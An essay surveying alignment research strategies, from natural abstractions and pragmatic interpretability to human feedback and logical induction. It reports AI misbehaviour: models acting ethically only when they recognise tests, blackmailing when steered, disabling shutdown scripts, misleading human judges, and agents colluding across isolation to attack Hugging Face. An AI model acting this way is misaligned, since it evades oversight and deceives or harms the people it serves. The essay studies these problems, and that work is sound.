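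For example, suppose the internal signal *X* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks *Y* = *X*². The correlation is zero because the average of *X* and the average of *XY* (which is *X*³) are both zero. But an eavesdropper who receives 0 knows *X* exactly, and one who receives 1 can rule out 0. Mutual information measures how much *Y* reveals about *X*, and here it is about 0.92 bits out of a possible 1.58. Correlation is a proxy for leakage, and it fails when someone looks for a way around it. Wentworth hopes to find a definition of "concept" that is as dependable as mutual information.

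Wentworth considers the natural latent the best piece of such a theory so far. In his 2025 update, he introduces it with the example of a gas in a box. The molecules collide chaotically, so any small uncertainty about their starting positions and speeds grows until almost nothing known about the start helps predict the gas's later state. The exceptions are quantities that do not change, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A superintelligence would face the same limit as a person, so both have reason to think about gases in terms of energy.

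A natural latent is a quantity that meets two conditions. An observer can recover it from many separate parts of a system, and once the observer knows it, the parts carry no further information about each other. A coin's bias nearly meets both conditions. After two thousand tosses, either half gives a good estimate of the bias, and someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second thousand from the first. When both conditions hold, the quantity contains all the information the parts share.

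### Four years of checks on the Plan

In his 2022 update, Wentworth reported that theory had advanced faster than he expected and practice more slowly. He and a colleague had both tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and basically failed. A similar calculation in a small image-generating network worked quite well. He said the gap between theory and practice could be a sign that the theory was losing touch with reality, but he was not too worried yet.

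Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell then spent three or four months, in late 2023 and early 2024, trying to build an image editor. They hoped a user could move one person's head in a picture by changing a natural latent inside the network. It did not work very well, and at the end of 2024 Wentworth called the project a pretty major mistake because they had learned so little from it. They had deliberately tried the easiest and crudest method at each step, so they could not tell whether the theory was wrong or only the implementation.

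Progress has also been slower than Wentworth expected. In 2021 he thought that alignment would have a workable paradigm, meaning an agreed set of questions and tools, within about five years. In his 2022 update, he still treated such a paradigm as good news to come. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up on the field reaching one soon, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. In his latest update, from December 2025, he and Lorell are looking for the next foothold and do not know what it will look like. Natural latents may show which quantities belong in a high-level law, such as the temperature and volume of a gas, but they provide little information about the law itself. They also leave open how a mind would represent those quantities.

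The update describes two ways forward. One is to keep studying which concepts suit which physical systems. The other is to train networks on real-world data and look for regularities in how they store what they learn, with singular learning theory as a probable foundation. A commenter objected that the basic version of that theory describes a learner that can compare every possible setting of the network, while real training moves in small steps from its current setting. Such training will effectively never find a solution with a thousand parts that are useless until all are in place, but it may find the same solution easily if the parts can come together in small groups that each help a little.

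Another commenter doubted the whole approach. He compared Wentworth to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for leaping from a few examples to the most general principles, though he admitted he had not followed the work in detail since the summer of 2024. More damagingly, he suggested that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds are built, so an AI with a different kind of mind might not share them. If he is right, Wentworth could succeed with gases, trees and cars and still have no concept to use as a goal.

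### The DeepMind team's procedure

Neel Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team had given up its aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team changed course partly because its own and others' progress had been disappointing, and partly because newer models had begun to do things worth investigating, such as recognising tests and cheating on tasks. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* had already argued that errors in the best tools rule out very confident conclusions, but that interpretability is still worth having among other safeguards.

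In the team's terms, a focused project begins with a theory of change. Suppose a researcher wants people to be able to judge how well aligned future models are. Test results will mean little if those models behave differently when tested, so she makes preventing that her goal. The team calls such a goal a North Star. She cannot experiment on future models, so she chooses the proxy task of finding a current model that behaves differently when it recognises a test and suppressing the difference. Before starting, she asks whether success would make her more confident of reaching the North Star, and she chooses another task if it would not.

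The researcher then tries the simplest methods. The team wanted to know why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They did not need to look inside the network. Confusion may not explain every model's resistance, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

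The team also allows exploratory projects, in which the researcher follows her curiosity for a fixed time. She should start with something that shares important features with future systems, such as a model that reasons at length before it answers. Very small networks do not qualify, because their quirks may not carry over. Every few days she asks herself what the main idea is. At the end she looks for a proxy task that could show that her insight is real. If she can't find one, she may drop the project or extend it once for another fixed period.

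Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin followed roughly this path in a project that the team supervised. They compared a reasoning model with the original model it was trained from and found that the two mostly made similar predictions. They differed most at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. The original model could continue such a sentence fairly well when given its opening words. Venhoff and Arcuschin guessed that it already had the skill but wasn't using it at the right times. To test this, they let the original model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

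The check in that project came after the discovery, which answers part of Ngo's objection that planning for impact steers people away from important science. The team accepts that undirected curiosity may produce the biggest breakthroughs, though its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research the field needs. They expect researchers to do plenty of it anyway because researchers enjoy it. But a two-week limit would have stopped most of the work in Wentworth's Plan many times, and Grothendieck's work too. The team says the limit should be longer where experiments are slow, but it is sceptical of long-term bets without clear milestones.

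### What Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it stopped noticing tests

The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it deliberately chose the most ethical action.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by changing the model's activations, the lists of numbers in which a network holds its intermediate results. Researchers can run a model on two prompts that differ mainly in whether the situation looks like a test, then subtract the non-test activations from the test ones. The difference, *v*, is a steering vector whose direction roughly corresponds to "this is a test". Later, when the model is working on a new problem with activations *h*, the researchers replace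 *h* with *h* − *cv*, where the number *c* sets the strength of the change. Lindsey's team got its best vector from a single pair of prompts. With that vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in roughly 8% of cases.

The result shows convincingly that the 0% was misleading, but the 8% is much less certain. The true figure could be higher, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of tests. It could also be lower, because the vector might carry some other concept that itself causes bad behaviour. The DeepMind team doubts this happened but thinks researchers must check for it. The team also considers today's alignment tests highly contrived, so neither number is much use for estimating how often the model would misbehave with real customers.

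The work that Nanda and his colleagues present as a lesson in proxy tasks did not begin with one. Lindsey's team wanted to see what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often. Some other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without increasing blackmail. A researcher whose proxy task was only to stop those mentions might have settled for one of these vectors and missed the more important effect on blackmail.

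Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a last check but not much help during the research, and he is wary of concentrating on them. The DeepMind team thinks his group can work this way because it has excellent research taste and early access to new models, where there is plenty to discover. The team doubts that most of its readers have either advantage. Focusing on objective tasks may be good advice for those readers, but Lindsey's example supports checking a finding against a task more than starting from one.

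### Sparse autoencoders

The team's stronger evidence comes from its disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 working on. These tools break a network's activations into parts that people can recognise. Individual neurons don't serve well as those parts because networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) described work on superposition as laying a foundation for the field's larger hopes.

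A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. If *x* is the list of activations and *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the directions in the dictionary, the autoencoder finds amounts *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on such that

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

with nearly all the amounts equal to zero. There may be many more directions than numbers in *x*. Training rewards a close match and penalises the use of too many directions at once. The hope is that each direction will stand for one thing that a person could name. Early results on small networks were exciting. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* mentions a combination of neurons for "God" in a network with 512 neurons, and recalls that by 2024 and 2025 the clarity had gone and everyone was confused again.

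Researchers can score an autoencoder by replacing a language model's real activations with the autoencoder's approximation and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 3, rises to 10 when they wipe the activations, and is 3.7 with the approximation. The autoencoder has then recovered 90% of what was lost. Nanda's team found designs that scored better, but it could not say what the scores meant. A score of 90% does not show whether the missing tenth is noise or includes a plan to deceive the user. After six months of this kind of work, the team felt it had learned little about the question it had wanted to answer, whether autoencoders could make any activation readable.

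The team learned more from proxy tasks. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, for instance to detect a harmful request. The team had predicted that a probe built from a few recognisable directions would hold up better on data unlike its training data, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing selected knowledge from a model. The team mentions one partial exception, which is that autoencoders gave better detectors of personal information, though not when the text was all in English. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that autoencoders did worse than steering vectors and ordinary probes when researchers already knew which concept they were after.

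The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, also working with the team, came across directions that were active only when a model could recall facts about the person or thing being discussed. Steering with these directions could make the model invent an answer to a question it would otherwise have answered with "I don't know", or answer "I don't know" to a simple question. The team still decided to put much less effort into autoencoders, and says it would have struggled to make that decision confidently from reconstruction scores.

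That seems right, though the verdict depended heavily on the choice of proxy task. Ordinary probes need labelled examples of the concept they detect. Researchers had such examples for the tasks where autoencoders did worse, but they may not have them when looking for a scheme that a model has hidden. The team remains interested in autoencoders for that purpose. Wentworth would draw a different lesson from the same failure. He wrote at the end of 2024 that sparse features are a real kind of pattern in the world but probably far from the only kind, so a tool that detects only them will miss the others. On his account, the researchers lacked a theory of what they were looking for, and choosing better tasks would not have given them one.

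### Gao's case for complete understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had defended less direct research against Wentworth, wrote *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in reply to the change of course. Speaking for himself and not his team, he thinks researchers should keep trying to understand networks fully. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which shows a program's inner state. Programmers can also look for a fault by making the program print messages as it runs, but each message reveals only a little and they may form the wrong picture. With a debugger, they may see at once that several of their assumptions were false. Gao expects full understanding to help most when researchers cannot settle a question from a model's behaviour, such as whether it is scheming.

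His other reason concerns future models. Developers who know why an alignment method works are more likely to know which changes will break it. He says that many pragmatic methods will certainly fail eventually, and that their users are just hoping the methods last long enough.

Gao agrees with Nanda's team that a field needs measurable progress, but he would measure the understanding itself. For example, researchers may claim that a circuit, a small set of parts inside a network, produces a certain behaviour. To test this, they replace the value of every part outside the circuit with its average and see whether the behaviour survives. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen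 channels and neurons. However, they trained new networks designed to be easy to read, and they have not shown that anyone can simplify an existing network to the same degree. Gao thinks they could extend the method.

Researchers are still very far from this goal. Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. His medium-term aim is a readable version of GPT-1, a 2018 language model with just over 100 million parameters. A January 2026 LessWrong post offered researchers a collection of models that nobody had interpreted, even though each had fewer than 1,500 parameters. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but defends the attempt as a big gamble that could bring large benefits.

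A sceptical commenter asked Gao what full understanding means, since no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. If it means being able to answer any particular question given enough time, the commenter argued, hidden structure elsewhere in the model could still overturn the answer. And if good approximate arguments are enough, the commenter asked why the work should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still liked most of the research Gao listed and thought much of it more likely than pragmatic work to apply to very different systems. Nanda's team does not want ambitious work to stop, but it would judge that work by its results on practical tasks, while Gao would use stricter tests of the explanations.

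Another commenter gave what may be the best argument for Gao's side. Pragmatic methods generally find a signal of bad behaviour inside a model, which developers then use to remove the behaviour. This favours models that behave badly without producing the signal. Developers can slow this down by using the signal to choose between methods and never training on it directly. If they understood what caused the behaviour, they could correct the cause and depend less on the signal. This argument matters most for capable models under heavy pressure, where the stakes are highest and there is the least evidence so far.

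Understanding neural networks has sometimes been useful in practice. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* mentions a 2013 study in which Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of explaining an image classifier to build a better one. It also mentions more recent designs that grew out of discoveries about how language models copy patterns. But most of these examples are improvements in performance, so they also show that understanding networks can speed up AI, as critics of the theorists had worried it might.

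### When the task replaces the question

Proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the DeepMind team's change of course, identifies this as the risk present throughout the approach. The team itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a test made of such cases and still miss every lie told without such a statement.

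One of the team's favourite proxy tasks shows how easily this can happen. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other researchers to discover it. This seems as close as anyone can get to testing whether people understand a model's goal. But the researchers could search the training documents, a small part of which was plainly suspicious, so some of the successful methods amounted to a clever text search. The team doubts that these methods would work on a model whose goal had arisen by accident, because there would be no such documents to find.

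To address this, the team keeps asking how the task might differ from the North Star and changes the task when it does. This helps only with differences somebody can think of. The most important difference, between today's models and much more capable ones, can't be studied directly until the more capable models exist. Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear late, which is an objection to this step, and the only response the procedure allows is to study each new model as it arrives.

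*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* predicts that researchers who test their methods on tasks will come to recognise only "the metric moved" as progress. Pragmatic interpretability is also supposed to value learning about the model, which a method can help with even if it doesn't beat a simple baseline. A higher score, meanwhile, may teach no one anything about the model. Research on a model's internals takes more work than prompting it but has to beat prompting on the same task, so the projects that survive will be the ones that do, whether or not they explain anything.

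The team's rules don't require this outcome. The team counts a successful prediction as a proxy task, so someone who claims to understand why a model deceives users can test the claim by predicting which small change to the prompt will stop the deception. Whether such predictions keep getting credit depends on the habits of researchers and reviewers. Tables of scores are easier to compare, and Wentworth's account of streetlighting suggests that researchers and reviewers will drift toward them.

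### When the bottleneck is the wrong one

Wentworth runs the opposite risk. His day-to-day checks are good at showing that a definition fails. He and Lorell talk through awkward cases, such as how to represent a rigid object whose simulated particles keep changing, and they write a quick simulation when they think an idea is ready. But these checks can't show whether alignment depends on the theory, because they only test whether it describes the world. He could arrive at a correct and beautiful theory of concepts, confirmed on gases and circuits, and then find that the developers' real problem was a different one.

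Evidence about whether abstraction is a bottleneck arrives slowly. Wentworth may learn that it isn't only when somebody aligns a capable system without a theory of abstraction, or when he completes the theory and it doesn't help. By contrast, another team may expose a badly chosen proxy task within months by trying the winning method on a different model. Wentworth's failed forecasts since 2021 show that the work is harder than he thought, but abstraction could still be a bottleneck.

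Wentworth could get better evidence sooner by borrowing a test from the DeepMind team. Nanda and his colleagues say they would welcome a complex method from singular learning theory or any other ambitious programme if it verifiably worked on an important task. A theory of natural concepts ought to predict which directions inside a network will keep their meaning on unfamiliar data, the task on which sparse autoencoders did worse than the team had hoped. If natural latents picked out better directions than an ordinary probe does, Wentworth would have his first strong sign that the lack of a theory of abstraction had been holding interpretability back.

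## The case for incremental work on current systems

Wentworth looks for a bottleneck because he doubts that ordinary methods will produce an aligned system. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, has much more faith in incremental work and thinks it can greatly reduce the risk even if nobody solves a central problem. If he is right, researchers don't have to choose between attacking such a problem now and preparing to attack it later.

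### The replies to Ngo

In December 2025, Ngo complained that the field had become "marginalist". Shah responded that he wished Ngo would acknowledge that some people really do think marginalist approaches can substantially reduce risk. Shah guessed that most people reject the idea that everyone dies unless somebody understands intelligence from first principles. He also wrote that the "vast, vast majority of progress in the world" happens through marginalist approaches, so people who think these approaches could succeed should generally lean toward them.

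Nanda replied that this was basically his own view. He doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, but he thinks incremental work can greatly reduce risk. He said he didn't know whether seeking a massive change of paradigm would achieve more or waste a lot of time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which his team wrote, similarly argues only that more researchers should take the pragmatic approach "on the margin", which is compatible with wanting some people to do something else.

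Ngo then said that "marginalist" had probably been the wrong word, because it covered two kinds of work. The first is done by people who have stopped trying to make models more aligned and mostly produce evidence to persuade politicians. This was the work he had criticized for not even aspiring to solve misalignment. The second does try to make models more aligned, but through engineering rather than science. He put nearly everything Shah defended in this second group, including reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble and giving human overseers AI help. Ngo wants more science, and he considers it one sign of science that people can know in advance whether something will work.

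Shah stood by his claim about progress with "engineering" in place of "marginalist", and noted that Ngo's use of "engineering" covers much of what most people call science. But he had already conceded to Ngo that people might not be able to tell beforehand that the methods he listed had succeeded, though he thinks those methods could make the difference between catastrophe and no catastrophe. A company could then have a safe system but be unable to show that it was safe. Aschenbrenner, who expects experiments on real models to solve alignment, worried about this in 2023. He guessed that improving methods step by step would end in an ambiguous result, and that developers would have to either gamble on releasing the system or hold back one that was safe.

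Ngo does not believe that everyone will die without a deep theory, and he puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. But he can't tell whether most safety work helps, and agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability are about the only parts of the field that seem reliably good to him. Shah would put at least a 10% chance on any given part of the field making things worse, including the scientific parts, but he expects the field's overall effect to be clearly positive.

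Shah was surprised that anyone could be so doubtful about engineering and still think that things will probably go well. He reasons that the chance of success in a complicated situation tends to follow an S-shaped curve. In the simplest version, the chance is

*p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

where *x* measures how favourable the situation is. If *p* is 50%, raising *x* by 0.1 adds 2.5 percentage points. If *p* is 1%, the same improvement adds only about 0.1 points. Someone who expects near-certain disaster therefore has a reason to look past ordinary improvements for something much bigger, while someone near the middle of the curve should find many ordinary improvements worth making.

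Shah said this argument could fail if, for example, people had almost no ability to tell which changes are improvements. He called such views exotic, but Ngo says something close to this about most safety work, and his story about WebGPT is an example. So they disagree more about whether researchers can recognise improvements than about how dangerous AI is.

### How partial measures add up

Suppose a company has five safeguards, each of which would stop half of all disasters on its own. If they fail independently, together they let through only one in 32, about 3%, even though none of them solves alignment. But if all five depend on the model not knowing that it is being watched, a model that does know may get past all of them, and the company has little more protection than one safeguard would give it.

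People on LessWrong have argued about which case is more typical. One commenter denied that every field has a big central problem waiting for a particular technique, and said that medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess advance mostly through many small improvements. Someone replied that nearly every field has such a problem, but that in some, including deep learning today, people have already solved it and only the small pieces remain. The first commenter answered that many researchers did not notice when deep learning's central problem was solved, so it can be reasonable to bet on methods that don't obviously suffice. That is a fair point, but if researchers often fail to recognise central problems, they should also hesitate to say that alignment has none.

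A LessWrong post from early 2026 compares alignment to making steam engines safe. Its author used language models to estimate that steam-engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work between about 1700 and 1900, and that AI safety has had 3,600 to 27,000 so far. These estimates are very rough, and the language models disagreed with each other. The author thinks AI safety is probably harder than steam-engine safety but easier than the Apollo programme. He points out that most safety work consists of adding precautions one at a time and patching the holes until the result is safe enough.

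The history of steam supports the theorists too. Engineers improved valves, tested materials and inspected boilers, but people also had to develop thermodynamics, a new branch of physics. The author concedes that alignment may need something similar. Both kinds of work went on at the same time, while boilers kept exploding. Each explosion killed only the people nearby, so everyone else could learn from it. Yudkowsky thinks this will not be true of AI.

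Transformer reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to levels people accept from nuclear reactors. Cutting a risk by a factor of a million takes about twenty improvements that each independently halve it. Incremental work could therefore save many lives in expectation and still leave a risk that no regulator would accept from a nuclear reactor.

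Defenders of incremental work can argue that disaster isn't certain without a complete solution. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* argues that AI systems are likely to try to defeat humanity unless people take specific, difficult countermeasures. It still rejects the argument that nobody has worked out how to align an AI, so "we're doomed" if very powerful systems come soon.

Developers might also make the problem easier by building less dangerous systems. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* considers it plausible that people could get many of the benefits of superintelligence from large numbers of fast AI agents that are only somewhat smarter than humans, and that this would probably be notably safer. Methods that work on today's models would then have to work across a much smaller gap in capability. But the essay defines the alignment problem in terms of superintelligent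 agents because the worry is that developers are on a path to building them. Better engineering will not change that, so this approach depends on companies or governments deciding not to build such agents.

### Prosaic alignment

An older argument for studying existing systems comes from Paul Christiano's *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), which asked what would happen if people built AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, mostly by making networks larger and training them more. Christiano called this "prosaic" AGI and argued that researchers should start working on aligning it. They could already experiment with its likely ingredients, whereas anyone preparing for another kind of AI had to guess what it would be like. Prosaic AGI might also arrive before anyone had a deeper theory. And if it proved impossible to align, people would want to know early enough to avoid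 building it.

The large language models companies have built since then are much closer to what Christiano described than to the idealised agents theorists were studying at the time. This supports his choice of subject, though it doesn't show that such systems can be aligned. Christiano wanted more than small improvements. He wanted methods that would keep working as systems became more capable, and he later worked on ELK for that reason. But his essay gave people a reason to see work on current systems as work on the real problem.

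In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano accepted that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn from experiments and failures before then. Researchers have small models of alignment failures, for example, and standards of interpretability that they can't yet meet. He worried more that developers might build AGI without solving these problems, since nothing forces them to solve them first. He thought that having one critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists.

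In the comments on Soares's survey of alignment plans, Christiano gave related advice: researchers should work on the hardest concrete difficulties they can understand, while accepting that they can't anticipate every problem. One critic answered that this assumes stating the problem concretely isn't the hard part. Christiano replied that a difficulty is concrete if people can discuss examples of it and explain why it defeats particular approaches, even if they can't state it formally. Soares's sharp left turn did not yet seem concrete to him in that sense. This method will miss difficulties that nobody can illustrate, but it keeps researchers from working for years on one that may not exist.

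### What learning from human feedback fixed

Learning from human feedback is the best example of incremental alignment work that came into general use. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily specify. For example, almost anyone can watch two attempts at a backflip and choose the better one, though few could write a formula to score them.

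In their method, a person compares pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If clips A and B have scores *R*ᴬ and *R*ᴮ, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

1/(1 + e^(*R*ᴮ − *R*ᴬ)).

If the reward model gives attempts A and B equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that the person prefers A, and if A leads by one point, the chance is about 73%. The system is then trained to earn high scores, and the person judges more of its attempts, which improves the reward model. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

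OpenAI later applied the method to language models. A model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues had people write good answers for a model to imitate and then rank the model's own answers, and they trained the model on those rankings. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way, and other companies adopted the approach.

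This was progress on alignment, since the models became much better at doing what users wanted, and it required no theory of goals. But the method rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it.

Language models can also learn to mislead people without being deliberately trained to do so. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The judges approved more answers after the models were trained, but the models were no better at the tasks. The judges' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18%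 on the programs.

Someone could easily catch the robot hand by looking from another angle, and Wen's team could catch the language models because it already knew the right answers. Developers will have neither advantage when a more capable system does work that nobody can check. So human feedback fixed much of the problem for work that people can judge, but made little progress on the central problem of work they cannot judge.

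### Whether earlier systems give warning

Critics fear that this will happen to incremental methods in general. Researchers tune these methods on systems they can check, but the methods may fail on the first system they can't, when a serious failure could leave nobody to try again. Some AI company leaders share part of this worry. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that problems are especially likely when a system goes from less to more powerful than humans, because it then has far more possible actions, including "hiding its actions or deceiving humans about them".

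Defenders reply that capabilities rise in steps, so the problems will appear first in weaker systems. In a 2019 interview, Shah gave this as his main reason for optimism. He expected people to see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build unaligned AI. He said a likely crux was whether machine-learning researchers would solve the problems or apply temporary fixes that stop working on more capable systems.

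Shah acknowledges that his plans depend on this picture. In reply to Soares's survey, he agreed that his plans mostly don't address a sharp left turn. He was trying to solve alignment in the worlds he expected, and he found it hard to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump was so likely. In the same discussion, Ngo took a position in between, giving their view a probability of about 20%.

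The growth of the AI industry is some evidence for gradual progress. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that if capabilities rise gradually, we should expect huge investment in AI well before it becomes dangerous, whereas expecting a sudden jump gives almost no reason to predict investment either way. The commenter thought the investment that followed should shift the odds toward gradual progress by a factor of about two. Someone who was 90% confident in a sudden jump would then be about 82% confident. As the commenter said, this makes little difference to anyone who was already very confident.

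Even gradual progress does not guarantee useful warnings, because a system could gradually get better at hiding its faults. Anthropic's researchers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was behaving well because it recognised their tests, which counts in favour of incremental work. But they noticed because the model was not yet good enough at concealing what it knew. Developers also have to respond to warnings, and competition gives them reasons to choose the quickest fix.

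### The attack on Hugging Face

Both sides can cite a July 2026 incident. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published by OpenAI, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

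METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers.

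Defenders of incremental work can say that this is the kind of warning they predicted. The agents did something seriously wrong while people could still stop them, and they left enough of a record for outsiders to reconstruct what happened. They apparently put too much weight on how they would be scored, a fault that engineers have known about since the robot hand and can measure and train against. OpenAI responded by pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

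Advocates of working directly on the central problems can point out that OpenAI did not identify its own agents until a week after the attack had ended, four days after the victim had made it public. The isolation was a safeguard, and when it failed, hundreds of agents failed together. That is a bad sign for anyone who hopes to multiply the benefits of many independent precautions. More capable agents might also have left no readable messages. A week's delay was tolerable in July, but it would not be if the agents could do irreversible harm in a day.

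A later decision by OpenAI bears on Shah's old question about temporary fixes. In September the company shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In this case people saw the warning before the public had the model, and they acted on it by giving up a product launch. But two months after its agents had gone far outside their task, OpenAI still could not make its newest model reliably stay in scope. People can check whether a model stays in scope, at least for now, so this ought to be among the easier problems for incremental methods.

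## What theory-first programmes in alignment have produced

Incremental methods have a record that people can check, from the backflipping robot to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Researchers who wanted to understand minds and learning first have also had time to build one. In 2013, MIRI made agent foundations its main work, which started from ideal reasoners and had little to do with the neural networks that companies were training. Some mathematicians later began using singular learning theory to study how such networks develop.

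### Betting on the digits of π

Logical induction is probably the best-known result in agent foundations. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what a person knows. For example, someone may have a program that computes the 87,653rd digit of π and still not know whether that digit is odd or even. She could find out by thinking for longer or running the program, without observing anything new.

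Standard probability theory does not allow this. By its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. In the logician's sense, any statement implies a true one, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is a 7. A person who obeys the law must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The theory describes someone who has already worked out every consequence of what she knows.

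*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow process proves theorems one at a time, and the market has to set sensible prices before the proofs arrive.

Under this definition, the prices are sensible if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time (roughly, without the amount of computing growing explosively) can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

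Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for a share that pays a dollar if a particular distant digit of π is a 7. A trader who sells one share for each such digit pays out on about one in ten, so she makes about 20 cents a share and her profits never stop growing. To satisfy the definition, the price has to approach 10 cents. If there were a quick way to predict the digits, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to follow those predictions instead.

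The market's prices must also be consistent across related claims, even before those claims are settled. Suppose "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" are each priced at 80 cents. A trader who sells one of each collects $1.60 and can never owe more than a dollar, since at most one claim can be true. If the same mispricing occurred for program after program, she could get rich without running any of them.

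Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this standard, and proved that it has many of the properties people had separately wanted in a good reasoner. The algorithm can even handle statements about its own prices, such as "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". A price below 50 cents would make that statement true, and any other price would make it false. The price converges to 50 cents, and gets so close that no trader can profit from knowing which side it is on.

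This was real progress on a problem that the statistician I. J. Good had recognised by 1950. Yudkowsky later represented the same problem as Beth's work on adding up tiny vectors, so MIRI had found something like its own calculus before he wrote the dialogue.

### Why no alignment method followed

The paper describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power, does not select which questions to work on, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run.

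The theorem's guarantees hold only in the long run, which is a severe restriction. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, because a finite run of bad prices never gives a trader unlimited profits. The theorem therefore gives an engineer no information about whether a system will be safe next year.

The result also concerns beliefs, not goals. Better mathematical judgement would help Soares's diamond-maker as much as it would help a system that cures diseases, and logical induction offers no way to give a system one goal instead of the other. Today's networks aren't logical inductors, so engineers would have to show that the two are similar enough before applying the theorems to networks.

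People have defended this kind of research on two grounds. The more ambitious hope is that a precise theory will become the blueprint for an agent that its designers understand, but logical induction did not become such a blueprint. The more modest hope is that clearer concepts will help developers predict and fix problems, even if nobody runs the equations. Logical induction may still help in that way. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Demski describes it as pointing to an important shift in perspective, which he had tried to explain in several essays that year.

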